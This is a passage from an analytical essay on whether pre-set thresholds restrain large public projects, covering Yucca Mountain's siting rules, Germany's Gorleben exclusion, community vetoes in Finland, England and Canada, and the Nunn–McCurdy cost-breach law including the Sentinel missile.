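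The department next turned to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (Las Vegas Sun, *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity*). The lead scientist, Ciedziel (2006), describes the university's attempt in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*. Contamination spoiled the early measurements, and after moving to a cleaner laboratory the team had time to measure only seven of its tunnel samples. One, from the Drill Hole Wash fault, measured 1,590, above the fallout level. Another from the same fault zone measured 1,160, and one from the Sundance fault measured 920. The team had no time to repeat the measurements, and it couldn't recheck most of the earlier samples because previous tests had used them up. Others were in a trailer that rodents had infested and somebody had sprayed with chlorine bleach.

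Ciedziel could not determine why the two national laboratories disagreed. Judging by the chlorine and tritium together, a little water probably reaches the repository level within decades at a few faults. How much water gets there, and how quickly it moves on, remained unsettled. In any case, both studies appeared in 2006, five years after the department stopped applying the groundwater condition to Yucca Mountain.

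### Standards written for a single site

Like the groundwater condition, the EPA's general standard for repositories looked hard for Yucca Mountain to meet. The 1984 guidelines required a site to comply with this standard, which from 1985 capped the total amount of each radioactive substance that could escape over 10,000 years. Spent fuel contains carbon-14, which can escape as carbon dioxide. The EPA had mainly considered repositories below the water table, where water would trap the gas. The Yucca Mountain repository would sit above the water table in cracked, air-filled rock, so gas from failed containers could drift up to the surface. The limit was about a tenth of the carbon-14 in the fuel, and by the early 1990s the site seemed quite likely to exceed it.

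The carbon-14 limit was a rather odd measure of danger. Escaped gas would mix into the whole atmosphere and give any one person a very small dose. The harm looks large only if one adds those doses over billions of people and thousands of years, and radiation experts disagree about whether such a sum is a valid measure of harm.

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told the EPA to write a new standard for Yucca Mountain alone, expressed as a dose to individuals and consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The total release limits no longer applied there, and the NRC had to bring its licensing rules into line with the new standard.

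In August 1995 the academy recommended judging the repository as a whole by the risk to individuals, and warned that a repository could meet a separate requirement for each of its parts and still be deficient. The EPA issued its standard in June 2001. For 10,000 years, the most exposed person living nearby was to receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the repository, about a twentieth of what Americans typically get from natural sources. The standard also set limits for groundwater and for the effects of someone accidentally drilling into the waste. The NRC published matching rules on 2 November, and the department published its own on 14 November.

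Under the Department of Energy's new rule, 10 CFR 963, the energy secretary would judge whether a repository at Yucca Mountain was likely to meet the radiation limits. The judgement would rest on a total system performance assessment, a chain of computer models that forecast how water moves through the mountain and how the containers corrode, and from these estimate the dose to people living nearby. Groundwater movement remained an input, but no particular travel time would disqualify the site. The department listed 13 disqualifying conditions from its old guidelines and found no counterpart for any of them in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rules.

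To see the difference this makes, suppose all the containers at a site fail at once and the waste then moves as fast as the water.

| | Fast water, durable containers | Slow water, weak containers |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater travel time | 100 years | 5,000 years |
| Containers last | 20,000 years | 500 years |
| Groundwater condition of 1984 | Disqualified | Passes |
| Waste first reaches people after | 20,100 years | 5,500 years |
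| Dose within 10,000 years | None | Some, possibly above the limit |

The old condition disqualifies the site that keeps waste away from people for longer, which is essentially why the academy preferred to assess the whole system. But the site with fast water looks good only because of the forecast for its containers, and nobody has observed a container for 20,000 years. If that forecast is wrong, little else at the site would keep the waste away from people.

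At the NRC's insistence, the 1984 guidelines had prohibited the Department of Energy from using engineered barriers, such as containers, to make up for an inadequate site. When critics of the new rule pointed this out, the department replied that the prohibition was meant for the stage of comparing several sites. This is only partly convincing, because the prohibition also makes sense for a single site. The department noted, more convincingly, that the 1982 Act itself told the NRC to require several barriers, natural and engineered.

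The containers in the first column of the table fail only after 10,000 years, so the cutoff matters a great deal there. In the real forecasts, too, the highest doses came long after 10,000 years. The academy had found no scientific reason for the cutoff and had advised the EPA to look at the time of greatest risk, which could be anywhere up to about a million years ahead. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the cutoff. The court held that Congress had ordered the EPA to follow the academy's findings and that the EPA had not done so on this point. In 2008 the EPA kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then up to a million years.

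Here a commitment made in advance did restrain the government. Congress had required the EPA to follow outside advice before anyone knew what the advice would be, and people could sue to enforce that requirement. Nevada also challenged the department's replacement of its own guidelines, but the court did not rule on whether the replacement was lawful. It held that the challenge was moot because Congress had approved the site by a special resolution in 2002.

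### Why the department changed the rule

Critics in Nevada said the department changed the rule because the site would fail it. The department replied that separate limits on each part of a repository are a poor guide to safety, and that its rules had to stay consistent with those of its regulators. Under the Act, a finding that the site was suitable was largely a prediction that the NRC would license it. The department argued that once the NRC had dropped its own travel-time requirement, it would be illogical to disqualify the site for missing it.

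The Department of Energy already had the academy's report when it decided in September 1995 to leave the guidelines alone. The chlorine-36 results came next, and in December 1996 the department proposed replacing the guidelines. In 2001 it attributed the change to "events beyond its control", meaning the decisions of Congress and its regulators. But the EPA and the NRC didn't propose their new rules until 1999, so the 1996 proposal could at most have been a response to rules the department expected.

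Other parts of the record favour the department. In 1990, before tunnelling began, a board of the National Academy criticised the American programme for fixing technical requirements for every barrier in advance. It recommended setting a broad goal for final performance and adapting the design to the rock as more was learned about it. The department may also have had reasons other than chlorine-36 to amend the guidelines in 1996. Congress, worried about the budget, had told it to concentrate on whether a repository at Yucca Mountain would work, and the revised plan it issued that May included amending the guidelines. The new rule also removed conditions that the site seemed to meet, such as the minimum depth of 200 metres. Saving the site would have required removing only one or two conditions, although removing all of them draws less attention to any one.

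The board's 1990 argument is a serious objection to any detailed threshold, because a sponsor learns during a project and a limit set early may turn out to measure the wrong thing. However, the board wanted flexibility about the parts and a fixed goal for the whole, and Yucca Mountain had no fixed goal. The EPA settled on a dose limit of 15 millirem only eight months before the secretary recommended the site, when the department had been studying the mountain for about two decades. If the government had set the dose limit in 1984 and kept it, dropping the groundwater condition would have been much easier to defend.

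A formal ruling under the old condition, before the Department of Energy replaced it, would have been the most useful evidence for deciding between the two accounts. If the site had passed, the critics would have had little left to complain about. If it had failed, the department could still have argued that the condition was a bad one, but it would have had to ask openly for an exception. In 2001 the department wrote that it had "no basis at this time" to find that disqualifying conditions existed, which is weaker than a finding, at the higher level of confidence, that they did not exist.

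Internal papers from 1995 and 1996 could also help, if they show whether the officials who decided to rewrite the guidelines were discussing chlorine-36 at the time. So could the department's decision to keep the 1,000-year condition for screening future sites, which is puzzling if travel time is a bad measure of safety. The department could fairly reply, as it said in 1984, that a crude test is useful early on, when nobody has the data to forecast the whole system. But a crude test keeps some value after better data arrive, and a failure at Yucca Mountain would still have been a warning worth explaining.

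Under the new rule, a forecast dose above the limit would in principle have disqualified the site. However, the department ran the models and could change the design whenever the forecast looked bad, for instance by adding metal shields to keep water off the containers. Such changes are not improper, since they may make people safer, but they make it unlikely that the sponsor will ever face a definite failure.

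Both accounts are probably partly right. Assessing the whole system was better science than testing each part separately, and it also freed the department from a condition that the site was in real danger of failing. Officials can sincerely accept a good argument when it becomes convenient, so their motives are a poor test of whether a threshold has held. According to the record, the department replaced the condition after evidence against the site had arrived and without ever ruling on whether the site met it.

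### How the project ended

In February 2002, after about $4 billion of study, the secretary of energy recommended Yucca Mountain and President Bush approved it. Nevada used its right to object, and Congress overrode the objection in July. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008.

The Obama administration ended the project in 2010, before any waste had been stored there. Barack Obama had campaigned against it, and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, came from Nevada. The administration called the site unworkable but did not claim it was unsafe, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the decision was made for policy reasons, not technical ones. Révolution Énergétique's *Pourquoi ce projet de stockage profond de déchets nucléaires a été abandonné* puts the official spending at $15 billion and the work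 completed at 13 kilometres of tunnels and 450 boreholes.

The disqualifying conditions therefore did not stop the project. In 2013 the appeals court that had struck down the 10,000-year cutoff ordered the NRC to resume its review with the money it had left, and in 2014 the NRC's staff concluded that the design met the rules for long-term safety. They did not recommend allowing construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary rights to land and water. The government had abandoned the site when it seemed likely to meet the replacement conditions, after spending years on it though it might have failed the original conditions of 1984.

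American Journal News' *O’Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a “complicated question”* recounts that the Trump administration tried and failed to revive the project in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Supporters of a revival have often mentioned the $15 billion spent, as though leaving the tunnel empty would waste it. Under the forward-looking rule, the money matters only for what it bought, which includes decades of data and a licence application that the NRC's staff had reviewed. A new site would need years of study to reach the same point.

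That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the $15 billion suggests. In 2008 the department estimated that the repository would cost $96 billion in 2007 prices up to its closure in the next century, of which it had spent about $13.5 billion. More than four-fifths of the total remained to be spent, so nobody could argue that the project was nearly finished. Anyone reviving it would also have had to settle nearly 300 objections at a licensing hearing, against a state that had resisted for decades.

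The cost of waiting is a better argument for revival. Because the government missed its 1998 deadline, it has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in compensation for storing the fuel themselves, and the payments continue. The forward-looking rule counts the payments still to come. They are a reason to find somewhere for the fuel soon, but they support Yucca Mountain only if it would be quicker than the alternatives.

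Donald Trump's second administration had also given up on the site by 2026, according to *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026). The department was now looking for states that would agree to take the waste. In July it announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which might host campuses covering everything from making nuclear fuel to disposing of it. *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that West Virginia had also offered sites, but its governor withdrew them after residents objected that they had heard about the proposal only after the state submitted it.

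The 1987 clause naming Yucca Mountain as the only candidate site is still in force, and the licensing case remains open but suspended. A department spokesperson acknowledged that the clause would need changing, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. Nevada's two senators introduced a bill in August to repeal it and rule the site out permanently. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, noted that the bill fits the White House's plan. Similar bills have failed since 2018.

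The groundwater condition also remains in force for every site except Yucca Mountain. If the department returns to the 1982 Act's selection process, it will have to screen new candidates against the 1,000-year limit unless it first revises the guidelines, which it reserved the right to do in 2001.

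## Waste sites that a community or a new authority could reject

Germany ruled out the Gorleben salt dome as a nuclear waste repository in September 2020. By 2021 it had spent about €1.9 billion on exploring the dome and maintaining its mine. The German parliament wrote the siting criteria and a recently founded company applied them, whereas the US Department of Energy had replaced its own siting conditions at Yucca Mountain. In Finland, England and Canada, local communities could refuse a repository.

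### Gorleben from 1977 to 2020

Germany began looking for a site in 1972 and considered only salt domes. In 1977 the state of Lower Saxony chose Gorleben for a complex that would include a reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and a repository. Public protest ended the plan for the complex in May 1979, but the salt dome remained a candidate for the repository and exploration began that autumn. For many years Germany investigated no other site. Exploration stopped for several years at a time and never produced final results, according to *Gorleben mine* by BGE, the federal company that now runs the search.

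Germany restarted its site search when it decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power. According to BGE's *§ 36 Salzstock Gorleben* (2020), the environment minister and the heads of the state governments agreed to start from a "white map", on which every region counts equally. Exploration at Gorleben ended in November 2012, eight months before the new Site Selection Act. A commission then advised on the search, and in 2017 parliament adopted a revised act containing the selection criteria. BGE, which applies the criteria, was founded in 2016 but was not entirely new, because it absorbed the company that had operated the Gorleben mine. A separate federal office reviews BGE's proposals, and parliament decides after each phase.

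Section 36 of the act deals with Gorleben alone. BGE had to treat it like any other site, and Gorleben would drop out automatically if it failed at any of four stages. When comparing sites, BGE could not count Gorleben's existing mine and decades of findings as an advantage.

That last provision departs from the forward-looking rule. A finished mine lowers a site's remaining cost, which is a legitimate reason to prefer that site. Parliament gave up this saving, presumably because people in Gorleben would not have trusted a comparison that gave their site such a large advantage.

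### The criteria and the result

The act first excludes areas with problems such as active faults, volcanic activity or damage from mining. At Gorleben this removed only the rock within 25 metres of old oil and gas boreholes. The site then passed every minimum requirement, most of them easily. Its suitable rock was more than 1,000 metres thick, against a minimum of 100, and it had 66 square kilometres of space, against a minimum of about 3.

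BGE next weighed eleven geological criteria. It lacked detailed data for much of the country, so it gave all salt domes the same ratings on eight of the criteria, using reference data from which the research at Gorleben was deliberately excluded. Ratings could differ between domes only on the other three. Gorleben did well on two of these, the shape of the rock body and how reliably geologists can predict its properties. It did badly on the third, the protection provided by the overburden, the rock and sediment above the salt.

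During an ice age, meltwater cut a channel about 10 kilometres long and 200 metres deep across the top of the dome. It stripped the older sediments from more than 5 square kilometres and left sand and glacial debris in their place. Some of this fill lies directly on the salt, which groundwater can reach and dissolve there. BGE rated all three indicators for the overburden unfavourable and the site as a whole "not favourable", which ended Gorleben's candidacy under section 36.

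### Whether geology or politics decided

Gorleben was one of 79 salt domes that BGE excluded from the 139 it considered after the first two steps, according to World Nuclear News' *Gorleben shuts after exclusion from repository site search* (2021). Local opponents traced the finding that the overburden was weak to a geologist's work of 1983. Politicians in other states had a reason to keep Gorleben under consideration, because excluding it made a repository in their own state more likely. The Daily Herald reported that Bavaria's government was already insisting that its region was unsuitable.

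People who think politics had already decided the matter can point to the order of events. Exploration stopped before the act existed. When parliament adopted the criteria in 2017, specialists had known Gorleben's weaknesses for decades. In July 2020, almost three months before the result, the local citizens' initiative called for the site's exclusion, partly because of its overburden (Bürgerinitiative Umweltschutz Lüchow-Dannenberg, *Die Endlagersuche geht in eine vorentscheidende Phase*, 2020). If opponents could name in advance the criterion that the site would fail, the people who wrote the criterion probably could have too.

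The overburden criterion also left room for judgement. Some domes with the same unfavourable rating as Gorleben stayed in the search. BGE explains that the problem affected only small parts of those domes but a relatively large part of Gorleben. It does not say how large a part is too large. The channel exposed more than 5 of Gorleben's 66 square kilometres, but the larger figure counts the salt at its widest at any depth, so the exposed share of the top must be greater than those figures imply. It would be useful to know the share of exposed salt at each dome that stayed in, because the political explanation would look much stronger if one of them was as exposed as Gorleben.

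The two accounts mostly concern different decisions. Politicians ended the exploration and reopened the search, though no geological result required it. The criteria then determined whether Gorleben could return as a candidate, and the published ratings support its exclusion. But the criteria were set after most of the money had been spent, so Gorleben is weak evidence that a threshold set before the spending will hold.

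The exclusion of Gorleben does show that an organisation can apply a threshold despite a large sunk cost, but the conditions made this fairly easy. Germany still had 90 other areas to consider, covering 54 percent of the country, whereas the US government had no other candidate when the evidence against Yucca Mountain emerged. Funding for the search did not depend on Gorleben either. By July 2017, about €24.1 billion had gone into a public fund to pay for disposal, according to *Disposal of radioactive waste* (2017), a page by KernD, the German nuclear industry's association.

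The restart has caused a long delay. The act aimed for a choice of site by 2031, but in 2022 BGE said that 2046 was the earliest realistic date. BGE plans to propose regions for exploration from the surface by the end of 2027. It began putting the excavated salt back into the Gorleben mine in late 2024.

### Finland's municipal veto

In Finland, the host municipality had to agree before the government could approve a repository even in principle. Posiva, the nuclear operators' waste company, studied four sites in detail and found them all technically suitable. In 1999 it applied to build at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors and much of the country's spent fuel. Eurajoki had at first vetoed a repository, according to the *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012) by the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future. In January 2000 its council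 voted 20 to 7 in favour.

The government gave its approval in December 2000, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) then allowed Posiva to start building underground research facilities, which it did in 2004. Eurajoki had therefore given up its veto before the expensive work began.

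The state kept its own power to refuse, because Posiva still needed a construction licence and later an operating licence. The government's approval would also lapse if Posiva did not apply for the construction licence within 15 years. Under the decision, Posiva would have no right to compensation if the government refused to let it build, which made a later refusal cheaper for the government and therefore more credible. Posiva applied for the construction licence in 2012 and received it in 2015. It began a trial run of the plant in 2024, and the safety authority was still reviewing its application for an operating licence in 2025.

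Eurajoki's vote is a weak test of whether a community will use a veto. Jalonen (2014) lists reasons why the council accepted the repository: residents were used to nuclear plants, benefited from them and trusted them, and the repository offered jobs. If the council had refused, the municipality would still have kept its spent fuel for the time being.

Sweden's experience is more informative because several communities there refused. In 1992 the Swedish waste company, SKB, wrote to all the country's roughly 290 municipalities asking for volunteers. Two agreed to preliminary studies, and both then voted in referendums to go no further. A third, Tierp, dropped out in 2002. The two that remained already had nuclear facilities, and SKB chose one of them, Forsmark, in 2009 for its better geology. The two communities had agreed beforehand to split benefits worth about $300 million, with three-quarters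 going to the one not chosen. The chosen community would gain jobs and investment from the repository, so both would benefit whichever site SKB chose.

### Withdrawals in England

In 2008 the UK government invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste repository and promised that they could withdraw until shortly before underground construction. West Cumbria, where the Sellafield nuclear complex stands, got furthest in the process. On 30 January 2013 its two borough councils, Copeland and Allerdale, voted to move on to a search for specific sites, but Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against. The government had agreed that both levels of local government had to consent, so the process ended before any drilling for the repository began.

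The government respected the refusal, but in 2014 it said that in the next attempt no single level of local government would be able to stop the others from taking part. There is a reasonable case for this change, since the borough that contains Sellafield had voted yes. But the government changed the veto after it had been used, much as an agency might replace a cost limit after breaching it.

Under the policy adopted in 2018, participating councils can withdraw until a test of public support, such as a local referendum, is held. The test comes after years of investigation, including deep boreholes, but before construction. Until then, a community receives up to £1 million a year for local projects, and up to £2.5 million a year once deep drilling starts.

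Councils have used this right too. East Riding of Yorkshire Council withdrew in February 2024, within a month of the announcement that South Holderness was under consideration. In Lincolnshire, talks lasted more than three years, until the county council withdrew in June 2025, after the district council had done so. Allerdale had left the programme in 2023 because the developer found too little suitable rock there. In mid-2025, two areas remained, both in Cumbria.

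### Canada's willing hosts

Canada set up its Nuclear Waste Management Organization in 2002, after an earlier programme had done sound technical work but failed to win public confidence. In 2010 it invited communities to volunteer, and 22 eventually did. Each could withdraw at any time until it signed a final agreement.

By 2024 two areas were left, both in Ontario. In the northwest, the town of Ignace declared itself willing in July and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to go forward in November. In the south, the municipality of South Bruce voted in favour by about 51 percent to 49, but Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose consent the organisation had also promised to obtain, had not yet decided. On 28 November the organisation chose the northwestern site. The project is estimated to cost about C$26 billion, most of it still to be spent, and needs federal approval before construction can start.

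Another Canadian project shows that a community's refusal can also hold late in the planning process. Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste at its Bruce nuclear site, and promised in 2013 not to build without the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's support. A federal review panel endorsed the project in 2015. In January 2020 the nation's members rejected it by 1,058 votes to 170, and the company gave up the site.

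### Whether the right ends before the heavy spending

| | Who could refuse | Until when | Spending by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorleben | BGE under the act, later parliament | Final choice of site | About €1.9 billion by 2021 | Excluded in 2020 |
| Finland | Municipal council | Approval in principle, 2000 | Surface studies; no underground work at the site | Accepted, 20 to 7 |
| England, 2008 policy | Borough and county councils | Shortly before underground construction | Mainly consultation and desk studies when used | Refused in 2013 |
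| England, 2018 policy | Participating councils | Test of public support | Desk studies and early surveys when used | Withdrawals in 2024 and 2025 |
| Canada | Host towns and First Nations | Final agreement | Years of site studies, including boreholes | Accepted in 2024 |

In Finland, the community's right to reject a site ended before the heavy spending began. In England, the right lasts through the drilling but ends before construction, which is likely to cost far more. Every English withdrawal so far has come early, when the developer had invested little, so nobody knows how the government would respond to one after ten years of drilling.

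A community may find it easier than the developer to refuse at a late stage. As the worked example at the start showed, a sponsor has more reason to finish as it spends, because less of the cost remains. The community doesn't pay that cost, so the developer's spending gives it no similar reason to continue. Saugeen Ojibway Nation could weigh the repository in 2020 much as it could have in 2013. Annual payments change this, because a council that has come to rely on £2.5 million a year loses that money if it withdraws.

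### The Blue Ribbon Commission's case for consent

After giving up on Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future to find a new approach. The commission recommended that the government seek volunteers, negotiate with them and sign agreements that courts could enforce.

The commission mainly argued that determined opponents at any level of government can delay a site for years and often defeat it, whatever their legal powers. Nevada had no final veto, yet it had fought Yucca Mountain since 1987. A formal right to refuse might therefore prevent few repositories that would otherwise open, and refusals would come earlier, when less money had been spent. The commission contrasted Nevada with New Mexico, where the town of Carlsbad had supported the nearby Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for defence waste, from the start. New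 Mexico's government was warier, but it gained confidence after Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency, rather than the Department of Energy, to certify the site, and the state itself kept control of a hazardous waste permit.

The commission's evidence comes from a few cases, and one of them, Spain, later failed. The commission had praised Spain for choosing a site for a central waste store in less than six years, through a process that gave regional governments no formal role. The region's government later opposed the store, and in 2023 Spain abandoned the plan in favour of storage at its nuclear plants. This supports the commission's point about opposition at any level, but also shows how hard it is to know whose consent is enough.

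The commission proposed that a community's right to withdraw without giving a reason should end no later than the licence application. By then the community would know the safety standards, and would have agreed to the terms of study and had the chance to approve the application. Afterwards it could withdraw only for cause, such as bad faith by the operator. At Yucca Mountain, this would have let Nevada refuse until 2008. That is late by European standards, although most of the project's cost was still to come.

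The agreements could also carry penalties. Under a 1995 agreement with Idaho, the federal government faces fines of $60,000 a day if it misses deadlines for dealing with spent fuel stored there, and the state can ask a court to stop further shipments. These penalties still protect the state after the waste has arrived, unlike a right to withdraw.

### A programme open to revision at every stage

The Blue Ribbon Commission also wanted the programme to proceed in stages and be revised as new information emerged. It took this idea largely from the National Research Council's *One Step at a Time* (2003), a report the Department of Energy had requested on how to develop a repository after site selection.

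The committee contrasted two ways of dividing a large project into stages. In linear staging, the developer follows one planned path to a defined end, uses the stages mainly to check cost and schedule, and changes the plan only when forced to. In adaptive staging, the developer expects to change the plan. At the end of each stage, it gathers what it has learned and sets out the options, including a return to an earlier stage. It then updates the safety case (the full set of arguments that the repository will be safe), publishes its findings, consults the people affected and explains its decision. The developer must be able to go back until the project is complete, though the committee expected reversals to become less likely over time.

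These reviews are meant to stop a series of small decisions, each sensible on narrow grounds, from adding up to an unsound project. They would help if managers had overlooked something or failed to put the evidence together. The sponsor in the worked example lost 12 even though every decision to continue was correct when it was made, and reviews would not have prevented that loss, because even late in the project an honest review would have recommended finishing it.

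A critic could object that adaptive staging has no fixed stopping point, because a developer that can revise the plan at every stage can respond to each bad result by revising it. The National Research Council committee thought that the metal shields the Department of Energy added at Yucca Mountain could have been an example of adaptive staging if the department had gone through the full review, but a critic could call the same change a way to avoid failing. The committee called its approach untried and left open how a developer should set the criteria for going forward or back. It also accepted that some trust was necessary at the start because the end points were not fixed, which is awkward when people want a threshold mainly because they distrust the developer.

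Supporters of adaptive staging can reply that first-of-a-kind projects change their plans anyway, and that staging at least makes the developer do so openly. They can also point to Yucca Mountain's old groundwater condition as a fixed limit that arguably measured the wrong thing. The Blue Ribbon Commission recommended that regulators set a general safety standard before a site is chosen, and that the developer publish basic siting criteria before inviting volunteers. The developer could then change its plans but would still have to meet the same safety standard.

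Finland's programme suggests that a flexible, staged project can work with safety requirements set in advance. Posiva moved in stages and could alter its design as it learned, but the government had issued the requirements in 1999, before it approved the site. The project could also end without Posiva deciding to end it, if the municipality refused consent, Posiva missed the 15-year limit, or either of the two licences was refused.

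## Cost limits in US law for weapons and spacecraft

The Secretary of Defense must end a major US weapons programme if its unit cost rises by a quarter, unless he or she certifies to Congress that it should continue. This rule is part of the Nunn–McCurdy law, which dates from the early 1980s. As with Finland's 15-year limit, the project ends if nobody acts, but the Pentagon nearly always acts to continue it. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 39 breaches of the higher of the law's two limits between 1997 and 2009, and names only two programmes that the Pentagon did not certify. NASA has a similar rule, except that Congress itself has to approve the continuation.

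### From breach to certification

The law's main measure is a programme's total cost for development, production and related construction, divided by the number of units. It also tracks a narrower figure for production alone. A rise in either figure can cause a breach, and officials measure the rise against two baselines. The original baseline is the estimate made before development began, and the current baseline is the latest approved revision. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives these limits:

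| | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% | The Pentagon notifies Congress |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% | The programme ends unless the Secretary certifies it |

Passing either percentage in a table row counts as a breach. The service that runs the programme, such as the Air Force, declares the breach after a quarterly review of unit costs. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 45 days of the end of the quarter.

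After a critical breach, the Secretary must find the root cause. Working with the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon office separate from the services, the Secretary also estimates what it would cost to finish the programme as planned, to finish it with reduced requirements, or to choose an alternative. Under U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the Secretary then has 60 days from the due date of the programme's cost report to terminate the programme or certify that:

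1. it is essential to national security;
2. no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement;
3. the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
4. it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
5. its management can control the cost from now on.

The Secretary can delegate the decision. For three programmes with critical breaches in 2011, for example, the Department of Defense left it to the under secretary in charge of acquisition.

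The Secretary must still restructure a certified programme to address the cause of the overrun and, with some exceptions, withdraw its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase such as full development. The programme then needs a new approval before it can sign most new contracts.

The trigger includes money already spent, but certification depends mostly on the programme's prospects, in line with the forward-looking rule. A programme can therefore far exceed the cost limit and still meet all five conditions. None of them requires the Secretary to compare the weapon's value with the remaining cost. The condition about alternatives covers only those that meet the existing military requirement, so a cheaper weapon that did 80 percent of the job would not count unless the Pentagon first relaxed the requirement.

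### Changing the baseline

Before 2006, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by rebaselining before the cost reached the limit. Suppose a weapon had a baseline of $100 million a unit, which put the critical limit at $125 million. If the Pentagon raised the baseline to $120 million when the cost reached that figure, the limit rose to $150 million. The Pentagon could rebaseline again at $145 million, and keep doing so to avoid a breach however expensive the weapon became.

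Congress added the original baseline to stop this (Congressional Research Service, 2015). In the example, $150 million is now a critical breach whatever the current baseline is. The change exposed much old cost growth at once. The first reports under the new rule, for 2005, included 17 breaches, 13 of them against the original baseline. In 2008 the Pentagon also limited when the current baseline could be revised, mainly to milestone decisions, major restructurings and events outside the programme manager's control.

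The Pentagon may still revise the original baseline after a critical breach, so a certified programme's later cost growth can be measured from its higher cost. With both baselines at $100 million, the first critical breach comes at $125 million. If the baseline is reset to the higher cost after each breach, the next two come at about $156 million and $195 million, so the Secretary can certify the programme three times while its cost nearly doubles. GAO found that 18 of the 47 programmes with breaches between 1997 and 2009 had more than one, and a missile-warning satellite programme, Space Based Infrared System High, had four.

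A reasonable argument for resetting the baseline is that otherwise a programme whose cost had doubled would remain in breach until it ended, leaving its managers with no limit to stay within. But the Pentagon could set a new limit for managers and still report to Congress both that limit and the total growth since the first estimate.

### How many programmes the law has ended

Of the 134 major programmes that existed between 1997 and 2009, 47 had at least one breach. They had 74 breaches in all, 39 of them critical. The two programmes that the Pentagon did not certify were the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defence system. The helicopter's cost estimate assumed that its manufacturer, Bell, would be building the same airframe for commercial customers, but that business never appeared. The missile defence system had performed poorly and faced further cost and schedule problems.

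The Pentagon also ended at least five other programmes that had breached their cost limits, including the Comanche helicopter and a new presidential helicopter, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason. On these figures, the law may have contributed to between two and seven terminations. This record supports the watchdog group POGO's complaint that a breach rarely leads to cancellation.

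Congress added the presumption of termination only in 2009, after 33 of the 39 critical breaches had occurred, so the record mostly reflects a weaker version of the law. For the ten years from 2012, the Congressional Research Service reports 12 critical breaches but not how many of the affected programmes survived.

Neither agency counts how many programmes the Pentagon restructured or bought in smaller numbers because of a breach. Since 2009, the Pentagon has had to restructure every programme it certifies. Changes in quantity are harder to interpret because they can cause a breach as well as follow from one. Suppose an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. An order of 100 costs $20 billion, or $200 million each. If the Pentagon halves the order, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises to $300 million, a critical breach. If development instead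 costs twice as much and the Pentagon doubles the order, the total rises to $40 billion but the unit cost stays at $200 million, so the Pentagon has no breach to report.

The Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer, and the unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent while the total cost fell by 36 percent. GAO found that changes in quantity had contributed to 41 breaches of the cost limits, 26 of which involved cuts. Some of those cuts were responses to rising costs.

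The counts also leave out a lot of cost growth. GAO found that nine programmes with no reported breach would have had a critical one if the law's percentages were applied to research and development costs alone. The Missile Defense Agency did not report breaches, and the law does not cover highly classified programmes or those too small to count as major. The counts also exclude programmes that the Pentagon cancelled before anyone declared a breach, and programmes that stayed under the limit by delivering a less capable weapon. Some of those cancellations and capability cuts may have been attempts to avoid a breach, in which case the law had more influence than the count of terminations suggests.

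### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a land-based nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, which the United States has deployed since 1970. The Air Force plans to buy 659 missiles, including 25 for development and testing, and keep 400 deployed. When the Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, it expected the programme to cost $77.7 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). That is about $118 million for each of the 659 missiles.

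In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost of its Sentinel missile had risen by at least 37 percent, to $162 million. This was a critical breach because it exceeded the 25 percent limit. By July, the projected cost of the programme was about $160 billion, or $140.9 billion for a modified version. The modified version would cost about $214 million a missile, 81 percent above the original figure. Most of the increase came from silos, launch centres and other ground construction.

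The Pentagon certified Sentinel that month, saying the programme met the legal criteria and was too important to national security to cancel. It also withdrew the 2020 development approval and told the Air Force to restructure the programme and reduce its cost.

The certification is easiest to dispute on the question of alternatives. The obvious one was to keep the Minuteman III for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that an independent study commissioned by the Pentagon in 2021 had recommended assessing this option. The Air Force said in January 2024 that it saw no viable long-term extension. Yet because Sentinel is late, the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. This suggests that a partial extension was more feasible than the Air Force's statement implied. The Air Force may still have been right,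 since it wants Sentinel to serve until 2075 and some Minuteman III parts are already in short supply.

Some critics would prefer fewer land-based missiles or none, relying on submarines and bombers instead. Congress had already ruled this out by requiring at least 400 land-based missiles to be on alert. The Secretary could therefore truthfully report that no cheaper option met the requirement, and did not have to consider whether the requirement was worth $141 billion.

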